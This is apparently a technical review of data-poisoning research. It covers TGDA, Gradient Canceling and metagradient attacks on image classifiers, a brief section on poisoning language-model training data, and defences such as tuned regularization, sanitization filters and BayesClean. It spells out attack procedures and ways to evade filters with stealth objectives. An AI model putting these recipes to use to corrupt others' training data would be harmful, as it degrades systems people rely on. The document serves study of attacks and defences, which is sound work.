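The digit experiments used 42,000 training images, 18,000 validation images and 1,260 poison points (3%). The label-flip baseline changed labels by a fixed rule and left the images unchanged. Accuracy drops are in percentage points.

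| Victim | Clean accuracy | Drop, label flips | Drop, back-gradient | Drop, TGDA | Hours, back-gradient | Hours, TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 | 27 | 1.1 |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 | 239 | 15 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 2,153 | 75 |

TGDA and the back-gradient attack did similar damage to logistic regression, but TGDA was about 25 times as fast. TGDA was also much more damaging to the neural networks. It lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 1.11 points, which more than doubled the error rate, from 0.87% to 1.98%. The back-gradient attack optimizes its points one at a time, which took about 1.7 hours per point on that network.

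The comparison does not show that the inverse Hessian is better than unrolling, because the attacks also differ in other ways, any of which could explain the gap. TGDA optimizes all the points together, keeps their labels correct and uses a generator, while the back-gradient attack flips labels and optimizes single points.

TGDA lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by 1.50 points. The drop was 0.57 points without the generator's initial training and 0.02 when the model did not train between updates. Restarting the model from its clean weights before each update reduced the drop to 1.27 points. Taking 20 generator steps for every training step increased it to 1.71 points but needed ten times as much computation.

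In another variation, the attacker maximized the training loss, the shortcut that turns the bilevel problem into a zero-sum game. The convolutional network's accuracy then rose by 0.42 points. Label flipping lowered each of the two networks' accuracy by only about 0.1 points, even when the attacker added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether poison transfers between models. Poison made against logistic regression lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by 0.12 points and the convolutional network's by 0.27. Poison made against the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points and the three-layer network's by 1.47, about as much as poison made directly against each of those models. In 2017, poison made against a convolutional network had hurt logistic regression no more than random label flips did. That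 earlier failure therefore looks more like the result of a weak search than a general property of poison made against deep networks.

### Colour photographs

Lu and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They left out the back-gradient attack because it would have taken too long. To make TGDA feasible, they split the data into eight parts and ran the attack on eight graphics cards. The attack took 162 hours and, with 3% poison, reduced accuracy from 94.95% to 89.41%.

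They also adapted MetaPoison, a targeted attack that looks two training steps ahead in a group of networks, to the indiscriminate objective. With 24 networks, the attack took 108 hours and lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 2.05 points, compared with 0.16 for label flips. We would expect such a weak result if a two-step look-ahead misses most of the lasting damage, but the two attacks differ in too many ways for this comparison to test the effect of look-ahead length.

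Accuracy drops are much larger in work on "unlearnable examples", where someone alters a whole dataset so that nobody can usefully train on it. When Lu and colleagues altered every training image this way, ResNet-18 reached only 17–20% accuracy, compared with about 86% when they left a fifth of the images clean. A modest amount of clean data undoes most of the damage, so these results are weak evidence about attackers who can alter only a small share of the data.

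### Gradient Canceling

TGDA's poison changed the convolutional digit network's weights by 74% of their size and lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points. Overwriting the weights directly, without poisoning, lowered accuracy by 24.78 points with a change of at most 50%. Much less accurate models therefore existed closer to the clean model than the one TGDA produced.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, used this observation in an attack called Gradient Canceling. The attacker first picks a bad model and then fits data to it:

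1. Change the clean model's weights directly to raise its loss, within a limit on the size of the change. Call the result $w^*$.
2. Compute the average gradient of the clean training data at $w^*$, written $g_{\text{clean}}$.
3. Adjust the poison so that its average gradient $g_{\text{poison}}$ cancels the clean one, by minimizing $\tfrac12\|g_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\,g_{\text{poison}}\|^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the budget.

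If the sum reaches zero, training that arrives at $w^*$ will stay there. Because $w^*$ is fixed, the attacker never retrains the model while optimizing the poison. Each update needs one product with the mixed derivatives at $w^*$, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. A network starting from random weights is not guaranteed to end near $w^*$, so evaluating the attack still requires retraining.

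With 3% poison, Gradient Canceling reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.73 points, compared with 5.54 for TGDA. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, it lowered a 34-layer network's accuracy from 66.65% to 53.43%.

The 2023 paper also shows that some bad models are out of reach for a given budget. In two-class logistic regression, let $t$ be the target model's score for a poison point, positive when it classifies the point correctly. The point's gradient can offset the clean gradient along $w^*$ by at most

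$$\max_t\;\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}\approx 0.278,$$

however extreme the point is. If the clean gradient's inner product with $w^*$ is $c$, the attacker needs a budget of at least $c/0.278$. For $c=0.1$ that is 36% of the clean data. Least-squares regression has no such limit, because the pull of a single point can grow without bound.

For a neural network, the same argument applied to the last layer gives a necessary condition for reaching the target parameters. The target chosen for ResNet-18 would have needed a poisoning budget of 129% of the clean data by the two-class formula, or about a third by the version proven for ten classes. A 3% budget therefore could not reach it, but the retrained network still lost 13.73 points of accuracy, compared with 21.69 for the target model.

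The limit also applies to a linear classifier trained on features from a frozen, pretrained network. An attacker may need more poison in this case than the formula implies, because she must find actual inputs that produce the features she wants.

### Why valid pixels matter

The main Gradient Canceling experiments allowed pixel values outside the normal range. A toy problem, fitting one weight to a list of numbers, shows how much this can help. Suppose the clean numbers are all 0, the attacker wants the weight to be 1, and she can add 3 poison numbers for every 100 clean ones. The clean gradient at the target is 1, so the poison must satisfy $1+0.03\,(1-x)=0$, which gives $x=34.3$. If poison values are capped at 10, the weight reaches only 0.29 and the validation loss is 0.042 instead of 0.5.

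On digits, Lu and colleagues also measured the attack with the poison clipped to the range of the clean data. At a 3% budget, clipping reduced the accuracy drop from 22.79 to 11.28 points for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 5.87 points for the convolutional network. They did not report results with clipping on colour photographs.

### The metagradient attack of 2025

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* returned to unrolling and computed exact hypergradients through the whole training run. It split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. The attacker could replace 1,000 of the training images, or 2.5%.

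She had the full training set and knew the victim's learning algorithm, including the architecture and the optimizer. She did not have the test images, and she did not know which random starting weights or data order the victim would use. The 1,000 positions were fixed in advance, so she could not pick the most influential images to replace. The attack then had these steps:

1. Start from the 1,000 original images and their labels.
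2. Shuffle the training data and train a new ResNet-9 from random weights on all 40,000 images.
3. Take a random batch of validation images and compute the hypergradient of its loss through the whole run, using REPLAY to recompute the training states that are not in storage.
4. Move each pixel and label value by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its hypergradient. Clip the pixels to between 0 and 1, adjust the labels so that they remain valid probabilities, and return to step 2.

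Because the attacker optimizes the labels as probabilities, an image can be labelled as partly cat and partly truck. A person labelling images by hand would not produce such a label, so this attacker has to control the labels as well as the images.

The victim network trained for 12 passes through the data, or 1,920 steps at a batch size of 250, although the settings table gives 18 passes, which would be 2,880 steps. By the earlier estimates, each poison update would take roughly six or seven times as much computation as training the network once.

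Poisoning lowered the ResNet-9's test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, nearly tripling its error rate from 7.6% to 22%. The drop in percentage points was almost six times the percentage of the data that the attacker controlled. The paper gives 83% as the accuracy of a single-layer network trained on clean data, so the poisoned ResNet-9 did worse than a far simpler model.

Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in the same setting. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* attributes the difference from the 2023 result to the requirement that poisoned images have valid pixel values. That explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Clipping pixel values removed only about half of Gradient Canceling's effect on digits, and the two CIFAR-10 experiments also used different networks and training recipes. The 2023 version of Gradient Canceling optimizes pixels but not labels,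 so some of the metagradient attack's advantage may come from its ability to change labels.

Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain the result, since label flips had little effect on ResNet-18. Optimized labels could still matter in combination with optimized pixels. The paper does not report a version of the attack with fixed labels, which would separate the two effects.

### Transfer to a standard recipe

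The attacker computed hypergradients on a metasmooth network. The same poison reduced the accuracy of a network trained by a standard recipe from 92.8% to 82.6%. This 10.2-point drop was about 70% of the drop on the metasmooth network.

The experiment does not test an attacker who lacks the victim's training data or a victim with a very different architecture. In TGDA's transfer results on digits, the choice of surrogate can change the damage by a factor of ten or more, so one successful transfer between related recipes is limited evidence about other transfers.

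### The attacks side by side

Budgets are relative to the size of the clean training set. The metagradient experiments replaced images and the other experiments added them, but this makes little difference at such small budgets. When Lu and colleagues tested Gradient Canceling on the convolutional digit network, replacing images lowered accuracy by 9.62 points and adding them lowered it by 9.55.

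| Attack | Budget | Victim | Limits on the poison | Clean accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-gradient, rerun in 2022 | 3% | Convolutional network, digits | Pixels optimized, labels flipped | 99.13% | 0.09 |
| TGDA | 3% | Convolutional network, digits | Generator output, correct labels | 99.13% | 1.11 |
| Gradient Canceling, clipped | 3% | Convolutional network, digits | Pixels in the clean range, correct labels | 99.13% | 5.87 |
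| MetaPoison, adapted | 3% | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Correct labels | 94.95% | 2.05 |
| TGDA | 3% | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Generator output, correct labels | 94.95% | 5.54 |
| Gradient Canceling | 3% | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Any pixel values, correct labels | 94.95% | 13.73 |
| Gradient Canceling | 3% | ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | Any pixel values, correct labels | 66.65% | 13.22 |
| Gradient Canceling, rerun in 2025 | 2.5% | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Valid pixels | 92.4% | Under 1 |
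| Metagradient | 2.5% | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Valid pixels, optimized labels | 92.4% | 14.4 |
| Metagradient, transferred | 2.5% | Standard recipe, CIFAR-10 | Valid pixels, optimized labels | 92.8% | 10.2 |

The metagradient and unclipped Gradient Canceling attacks did almost equal damage on CIFAR-10, but each has a practical limit. Unclipped Gradient Canceling uses pixel values outside the valid range, which an attacker can't upload as ordinary image files, while the metagradient attack uses optimized labels, which an attacker can't set if a separate team labels the images. No attack in the table caused a large drop in accuracy on colour photographs with both valid pixels and guaranteed correct labels, with the possible exception of TGDA, whose generator is trained to imitate real images but has no explicit bound on its changes.

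### Work from 2026

The metagradient result covers one dataset and one pair of training recipes, and later work has mostly addressed other problems. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* uses hypergradient ascent on both the features and the target values of the poison, but it attacks regression models.

*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) attacks digit classifiers by gradient inversion, searching for training examples that produce a chosen gradient. Like Gradient Canceling, this avoids differentiating through training. The attack exploits the fact that a ReLU unit that is off for every input receives no gradient, so training may never switch it back on. Accuracy losses were substantial after five passes through the data, although in some conditions the model recovered at the third pass and finished close to clean accuracy. The test was short compared with TGDA's, which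 trained victim models for 100 passes.

The same paper also tests an attack that changes no images or labels and only chooses which examples the model trains on first. This lowered accuracy too, but the model kept learning.

### Language models

The attacks in the table all target image classifiers, and none of the papers behind them reports a hypergradient attack on a language model. The closest experiment uses REPLAY to choose better fine-tuning data for a language model with two billion weights. An attacker can't change words by small amounts, as she can with pixels, so the data-selection method instead adjusts how many times each existing example appears in the training set. An attacker could in principle reverse the sign of the update to select the most harmful examples, but she would be limited to existing text.

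The effect of random poison is a baseline for any such attack. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained language models of several sizes, including one with 774 million weights, on text in which they had corrupted a known share $\varepsilon$ of the tokens. They compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching model trained on clean text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, so lower is better. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, $C\varepsilon^a$, where $a$ was not a whole number. The curves shifted during training, and at a fixed stage of training both $a$ and $C$ increased with model size.

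A fractional exponent is surprising because a smooth loss predicts $a=2$. Suppose the clean model sits at a minimum of both the training loss and the evaluation loss. Let $d$ be the difference between the poison's gradient and the clean gradient there, $H$ the Hessian of the training loss, and $G$ the Hessian of the evaluation loss. A small share of poison moves the weights by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}d$. The evaluation loss is flat at its minimum, so the first-order change vanishes and the loss rises by about

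$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,d^{\top}H^{-1}GH^{-1}d.$$

If damage grows with the square of the poisoned fraction, cutting that fraction from 10% to 1% would cut the damage a hundredfold. With an exponent of 1.5, the damage would fall only about 32-fold, so the exponent matters a lot for attackers with small budgets.

Halder and colleagues attribute the fractional exponent to a breakdown of smoothness. They propose that, in language models, training stops before the weights have moved far along the flattest directions of the loss, and that the poison affects where this cut-off falls. They support this modelling hypothesis with numerical estimates of the curvature, and derive exact exponents only for a simplified regression model with heavy-tailed data.

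## Attacks on regularized and defended models

The damage done by any poison an attacker can submit is a lower bound on the damage the worst possible poison could do to a learning algorithm. A strong attack therefore proves that a model is vulnerable, but a failed one may only mean that the search missed a stronger poison. The convolutional digit network, for example, seemed almost immune to the back-gradient attack but lost far more accuracy to Gradient Canceling at the same budget, because Gradient Canceling found more damaging poisons.

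An unrolled attack can fail to find damaging poison for several reasons. Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, and truncation, inexact reversal or chaotic training can make the hypergradient inaccurate or uninformative. The attacker can also be wrong about how the victim trains, and so optimize against the wrong procedure. This is a particular risk when the victim uses a penalty or a filter, because the poison can change how both behave.

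*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) seeks an upper bound on the loss that holds against every possible attacker, for learners who remove outliers before training. Finding this bound is harder when the learner fits the outlier rule to the poisoned data, because the attacker can then use the poison to change the rule as well.

Lower bounds also cannot rank two models by robustness. If an attack lowers one model's accuracy by 10 points and another's by 3, the second model may be more robust, or strong attacks on it may just be harder to find. This problem affects every comparison between defended and undefended models.

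### How a fixed penalty misleads

An L2 penalty tends to make learning more stable, meaning that replacing one training point changes the model less. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write the penalty as $\tfrac12e^{\lambda}\|w\|^2$, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. They criticize earlier attacks for keeping $\lambda$ constant regardless of how much poison was added, because a learner who tunes $\lambda$ would choose a different value on poisoned data.

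As a small example, suppose a model fits one weight $w$ to a list of numbers by least squares. Nine tenths of the numbers are 1, and the rest are poison with value $x$ between 0 and 10. A penalty of $\tfrac12cw^2$ shrinks the fitted weight to $(0.9+0.1x)/(1+c)$. The learner can tune $c$ on trusted data, where the validation loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$.

| Poison value | Penalty | Fitted weight | Validation loss |
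|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 1.9 | 0.405 |
| 10 | Tuned, $c=0.9$ | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Tuned, $c=0$ | 0.9 | 0.005 |

An attacker who assumes that the learner uses no penalty puts the poison at 10 and measures a loss of 0.405. That is a correct lower bound for a learner who never uses a penalty, but it greatly overstates the danger to one who tunes. Testing the same poison on the learner who tunes gives a loss of 0, which understates the danger. An attacker who expects the tuning moves the poison to 0, where no penalty helps, and gets 0.005. (With many weights, a penalty rarely cancels the poison exactly, because it can only shrink the weights.)

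### Optimizing the poison and the penalty together

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore treat $\lambda$ as a second outer variable. The attacker raises the validation loss by changing the poison while the learner lowers it by changing $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda}\,\max_{x\in\Phi}\;L_{\text{val}}\big(w_T(x,\lambda)\big),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\big(\nabla_wL_{\text{tr}}(x,w_t)+e^{\lambda}w_t\big).$$

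Here $L_{\text{tr}}$ is the training loss without the penalty. One backward pass gives the hypergradients for both the poison and $\lambda$. The partial derivative of step $t$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-\eta e^{\lambda}w_t$, so the backward pass also sums $-\eta e^{\lambda}w_t^{\top}a_{t+1}$ over the steps. This adds one inner product per step, which is negligible next to a Hessian-vector product. After each pass, the algorithm takes a gradient ascent step on the poison and a descent step on $\lambda$.

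In the formula as written, the learner commits to $\lambda$ first and the attacker responds. In practice the attacker usually submits her poison first, and the learner tunes afterwards. Moving second can only help the learner, since

$$\max_x\min_\lambda L_{\text{val}}\;\le\;\min_\lambda\max_x L_{\text{val}}.$$

Alternating gradient steps do not enforce either order, and at best they find a saddle point, where neither side can gain by a small change to its own variables.

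The learner's search can also fail to find the best $\lambda$. With a large share of poison, the learned penalty sometimes did slightly worse than a fixed strong one, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute to suboptimal values of $\lambda$. The measured damage is then a lower bound for a learner who uses that $\lambda$, but not necessarily for one who tunes more carefully. A tester could check this by retraining on the finished poison with a range of penalties and comparing the results on the trusted data. With a single $\lambda$, 20 candidate values would take 20 training runs.

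### What the regularization experiments found

The experiments used three binary classification tasks. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues averaged the results over ten random splits of the data, and all the numbers below are per repetition.

| | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 0 and 8 | Trousers and pullovers | Aeroplanes and frogs |
| Training examples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
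| Trusted validation examples | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Test examples | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Largest amount of poison | 1,750 (35%) | 1,750 (35%) | 1,750 (35%) |
| Weights in the neural network | 25,393 | 25,393 | 198,785 |

The attacker had perfect knowledge, including the trusted validation data. Each batch of poison contained 274,400 pixel values for the digits and clothing and 1,075,200 for the photographs. For each type of penalty, she made separate poison against each victim. Logistic regression gave this pattern on all three tasks:

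| Penalty on the victim | Without poison | As poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low error | Error rises significantly |
| Fixed, tuned on clean data by cross-validation | Low error | Error rises significantly |
| Fixed at a very high value | Higher error, especially on photographs | Error rises moderately |
| Learned together with the poison | Low error | Error rises moderately, and ends up close to that of the very high penalty |

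The learned $\lambda$ grew with the amount of poison and then levelled off. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights, helped about as much as L2, although L1 doesn't generally make learning stable. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated how vulnerable penalized linear classifiers are because it kept $\lambda$ fixed.

Poisoning raised the neural networks' error significantly without a penalty but only moderately with learned penalties. Regularization helped them more than it helped logistic regression, perhaps because a more flexible model gives the attacker more ways to change the decision boundary. When each layer had its own $\lambda$, the penalties usually grew faster in the later layers than in the first, which suggests that poisoning mainly affects the later layers. Test error was about the same with separate penalties as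 with a single one.

In an earlier, smaller experiment, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*) trained a network with 266,433 weights on 512 examples to tell dogs from fish. With a very weak regularization penalty, test error rose to as much as 12% when the attacker controlled 16.6% of the data. With learned penalties, the error rose moderately and stopped rising once about 10% of the data was poisoned.

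The 2023 study also measured how poison changes which features a linear classifier relies on. It compared the $k$ features with the largest weights before and after the attack, using an index that is 1 when the two sets are identical and about 0 when they overlap only by chance. For example, if the classifier kept 20 of its top 40 pixels out of 784, the index would be 0.47. The index fell as poison increased, but it fell more slowly with a strong L2 penalty. Learned penalties gave lower error but less stability than the strong penalty, as expected, because the learner tunes $\lambda$ only to reduce error.

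These results all compare lower bounds, so part of the apparent benefit of regularization could come from weaker attacks on regularized models. The experiments do not compare the attack with a different kind of attack on the same regularized models.

### The trusted dataset

The learned penalty works only because the learner tunes it on data that the attacker cannot change. Ordinary cross-validation splits the training set into parts and tests on each in turn, so after an attack every part can contain poison. The learner would then choose the penalty whose models best predict a mixture of clean and poisoned points.

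Carnerero-Cano and colleagues varied the size of the trusted set while keeping the training set fixed, and found that a larger trusted set did not always help the learner. With a learned penalty, a smaller trusted set gave lower test error on digits and clothing, but a larger one gave lower test error on photographs. The attacker also used the trusted set to compute her hypergradients, so a larger set helped her too, by keeping her poison from overfitting to it. If the learner could keep the set secret, more trusted data would presumably help only the learner.

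A learner might get some of the benefit of a penalty without gradients. Tuning one $\lambda$ on a trusted set is standard practice, and it doesn't require knowing that an attack is under way. Specialized methods, such as the data cleaning by Franceschi and colleagues, make more use of the trusted examples but need more computation.

### When more regularization hurts

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) warn in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that a stronger regularization penalty can make a classifier easier to poison, because it leaves the model less able to fit the few poisoned points.

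Logistic regression shows how this can happen. A training point pulls on the weights in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the point's label. Once a flexible model fits a poison point with $p=0.99$, the point has little pull left. If a penalty keeps the weights small and $p$ stays at 0.3, the point pulls 70 times as hard. The penalty also resists that pull, so the net effect can go either way.

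Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the learner tune the penalty on trusted data, while Koh and colleagues studied learners who delete outliers and train on what remains. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that the difference in threat models rules out a direct comparison. Their results support tuning the penalty on trusted data, but not raising it as a general precaution.

### Adding a risk of detection

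Data sanitization, the deletion of suspicious training points before training, is a common defence. Attacks that ignore it often fail. None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tested could evade five standard filters, each of which removed 5% of the points in each class. Their own attacks took the filters into account and, with 3% poison, raised the test error of a linear support vector machine from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. A defence that stops only the attacks its designers tried may therefore give false confidence.

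*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* applied the same concern to models that predict a number, such as an interest rate. Its attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. She is also limited by a second objective, the risk of detection $R$, which measures how suspicious the poison would look under a model trained on clean data. The combined objective is

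$$\max_{x\in\Phi}\;\alpha\,L_{\text{val}}(\hat w(x))-(1-\alpha)\,R(x),$$

where $\alpha=1$ means that the attacker cares only about damage and a value near 0 means that she cares mostly about staying hidden. The hypergradient now has an explicit part, from $R$, and a part that passes through training as before. Each term has to be divided by a reference value first, because otherwise the larger one dominates and the poison jumps abruptly from obvious outliers to ordinary-looking points.

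Varying $\alpha$ gives a graded test of a defence. A defence that works only at $\alpha=1$ catches only crude poison, so it is less reassuring than one that works over the whole range.

### Which defences failed

The study used four datasets, with 253 to 9,868 training examples, and poisoned up to 45% of each. It justifies this large share by arguing that an attacker who compromises one model of sensor may control many devices with little extra effort. It measured the gain from each defence as the percentage reduction in test error, so a negative gain means that the defence increased the error.

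| Defence | How it works | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| TRIM | Alternates between fitting the model and keeping the points with the smallest errors | How many points to reject |
| SEVER | Removes points whose gradients stand out from the rest | How many points to reject |
| Proda | Fits models to many small random groups, refits each on the points that it predicts best, and keeps the best model | How many points to reject |
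| Huber regression | Keeps every point but limits the influence of large errors | The size at which an error counts as large |
| DUTI | Looks for training points that conflict with a small trusted set | The trusted set |

When the attacker aimed only to cause damage, some defences helped at poisoning rates below about 15% but did harm above that. When the attacker aimed mostly to stay hidden ($\alpha=0.1$), most defences had a negative gain. Huber regression did poorly at every setting on all the datasets except the one on household appliance energy use.

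TRIM, SEVER and Proda tended to work at low poison shares and fail at high ones. According to the study, this is because each defense evaluates points using a model that the poison has already shifted. In an artificial example with one feature, TRIM failed at around 24% poison even though it was given the exact number of poison points. At that share, the fitted line had moved so far that some clean points had larger errors than the poison, so TRIM removed clean points and kept poison.

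The experiments may overstate how badly these defences do in some cases, because all the defences that needed a rejection rate used 40%, whatever the amount of poison. At 10% poison, such a defence discards at least 30 clean points of every 100 training points, even if it finds all the poison. At 45% poison, it keeps at least 5 poison points among the remaining 60. Some of the harm therefore comes from a poorly set rejection rate, although a real defender would not know the right rate either.

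The percentages can also be misleading at low values of $\alpha$. Stealthier poison did less damage to undefended models, so a large negative gain can correspond to a small absolute increase in error.

The results for neural networks with two hidden layers were broadly similar. Undefended networks had larger test errors under attack than linear models, and most defences were inadequate once the attacker accounted for detection. On the loan data, the defences did worse overall for networks than for linear regression.

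The regression study set these victims' L2 penalty $\lambda$ to zero because cross-validation on clean data had chosen very small values. But the 2023 experiments had shown that a value chosen on clean data can work poorly when the training data is poisoned. The regression study therefore doesn't show how well a penalty tuned on trusted data would have worked, alone or with a filter.

### BayesClean

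The same paper proposes a defence called BayesClean, which does not require a trusted set or an estimate of the poison share. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a predicted value $\mu_i$ for each training point and a variance that describes how uncertain the prediction is:

$$\sigma_i^2=\hat\beta^{-1}+x_i^{\top}\Sigma\,x_i.$$

The first term is the estimated noise in the data, and the second is the uncertainty about the weights, whose covariance matrix is $\Sigma$. More clean data would normally shrink the second term. Poison that follows a different pattern from the clean data can raise the noise estimate, because no single line fits both. The higher estimate widens the band of acceptable values.

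The defence then works in three steps:

1. Fit the Bayesian model to all the data, including any poison.
2. Accept the points close to their predicted values, flag those somewhat further away, and reject the rest. The thresholds are 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations.
3. Train the final model on the accepted points. The experiments discarded the flagged points too.

A threshold of 0.5 is strict. If the errors of clean data are normally distributed, only about 38% of the points lie within half a standard deviation of their predictions, so a defender would discard more than half of a clean dataset. This estimate uses the rule as described in words, but the printed formula compares $|y_i|$ with $|\mu_i+0.5\sigma_i|$, which would reject a point exactly at its predicted value of −2 when $\sigma_i$ is 1.

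BayesClean was competitive with the other defences when there was little poison and the attack was not stealthy. When the poison share exceeded roughly 20–30%, it did better than most of them, including against stealthy attacks, and its gain was more stable as the poison increased. Although its Bayesian model is linear, it was also competitive in most of the neural network experiments, where it was most useful against large amounts of stealthy poison. Gains were negative in some of these experiments.

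DUTI also did well, except on the Boston housing data. It had only 8 trusted points there, compared with 48 to 296 on the other datasets, which may explain the failure.

The evidence that BayesClean works is weaker than the evidence that the other defences fail. A successful attack proves that TRIM can fail, but BayesClean has only withstood an attacker who did not know about it and did not optimize against it, so a different attack might still break it. The next test should be an attack that includes BayesClean in the victim's training.

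### Can an attacker unroll through a defence?

An attacker can unroll through any smooth defence. For example, if the defender tunes a penalty $\lambda$, the attacker can compute how $\lambda$ and the weights respond to the poison. Unrolling also works on Huber regression, because its training gradient changes continuously even though its curvature jumps.

Deleting points is different. A filter gives each training point a score and keeps it only if the score is below a threshold, so each point's weight in the training loss is either 1 or 0. Suppose that nine tenths of the numbers are 0, the rest are poison at $x$, and the filter deletes anything above 8. The model fits the mean, and the validation loss is $\tfrac12w^2$. The attacker's hypergradient behaves like this:

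| Poison value | Kept? | Fitted weight | Validation loss | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | Yes | 0.79 | 0.312 | 0.079 |
| 8.1 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the poison point is at 7.9, just inside the filter's threshold, the hypergradient is correct for tiny changes and points toward the threshold. A step past the threshold causes the filter to remove the point. At 8.1 the hypergradient is zero, so gradient ascent stops there with no damage done, and automatic differentiation reports no error. A tester who unrolled training and filtering together could wrongly conclude that the filter had defeated the attack, when the search had stopped only because the hypergradient was zero.

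Filters that depend on the data are harder still to handle. TRIM alternates between selecting points and fitting the model, so a small change to the poison can alter which clean points it keeps, and this in turn changes the next fit and the next selection. The hypergradient is exact only while every selection stays the same, just as the gradient through a ReLU network is exact only while each unit stays on or off.

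Koh and colleagues avoid differentiating through the filter by turning it into a constraint. Their attacker uses only poison points that the filter would accept, so it can treat the learner as training on everything. With the filter fixed, this is the original bilevel problem with a smaller feasible set $\Phi$, which the usual projection step can enforce if the set is simple enough. Their algorithm then refits the filter to the new poison and repeats. This works for filters based on the centre of each class, because 3% poison moves those centres only a little. For such filters, fitting the filter once to clean data was enough for an effective attack.

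The method assumes that the filter deletes no clean points, which is not true of filters that always remove 5% of each class. It therefore ignores any damage from poison that makes the filter discard useful clean data. Koh and colleagues note that this simplification favours the defender, so the attack may understate the worst-case damage.

The risk term in the regression study is a looser version of the same idea. Since $R$ is smooth, gradient ascent works even if the attacker doesn't know the filter. However, a penalty for looking suspicious only approximates a particular filter's rule, so a poor result may reflect a poor approximation. The paper uses a penalty partly because the region a filter rejects can be very complex, even when the attacker knows the filter.

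A third option is to replace the threshold with a gradual one when computing gradients. In the example above, the poison's weight could fall from 1 to 0 as $x$ passes 8, following a logistic curve with a width of 0.5. Gradient ascent on this smoothed problem stops at about 6.8. The real filter keeps that point, and the loss is 0.23, compared with just under 0.32 for the best poison. A narrower curve would approximate the filter better, but the slope would change so quickly near the threshold that hypergradients would again be useful only for tiny steps.

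With either a constraint or a smoothed filter, the tester still has to run the finished poison through the real defence and retrain the model to get a valid lower bound. Neither the 2023 nor the 2026 study unrolls training through a defence that deletes points, so neither shows how much more damage such an attack would do.
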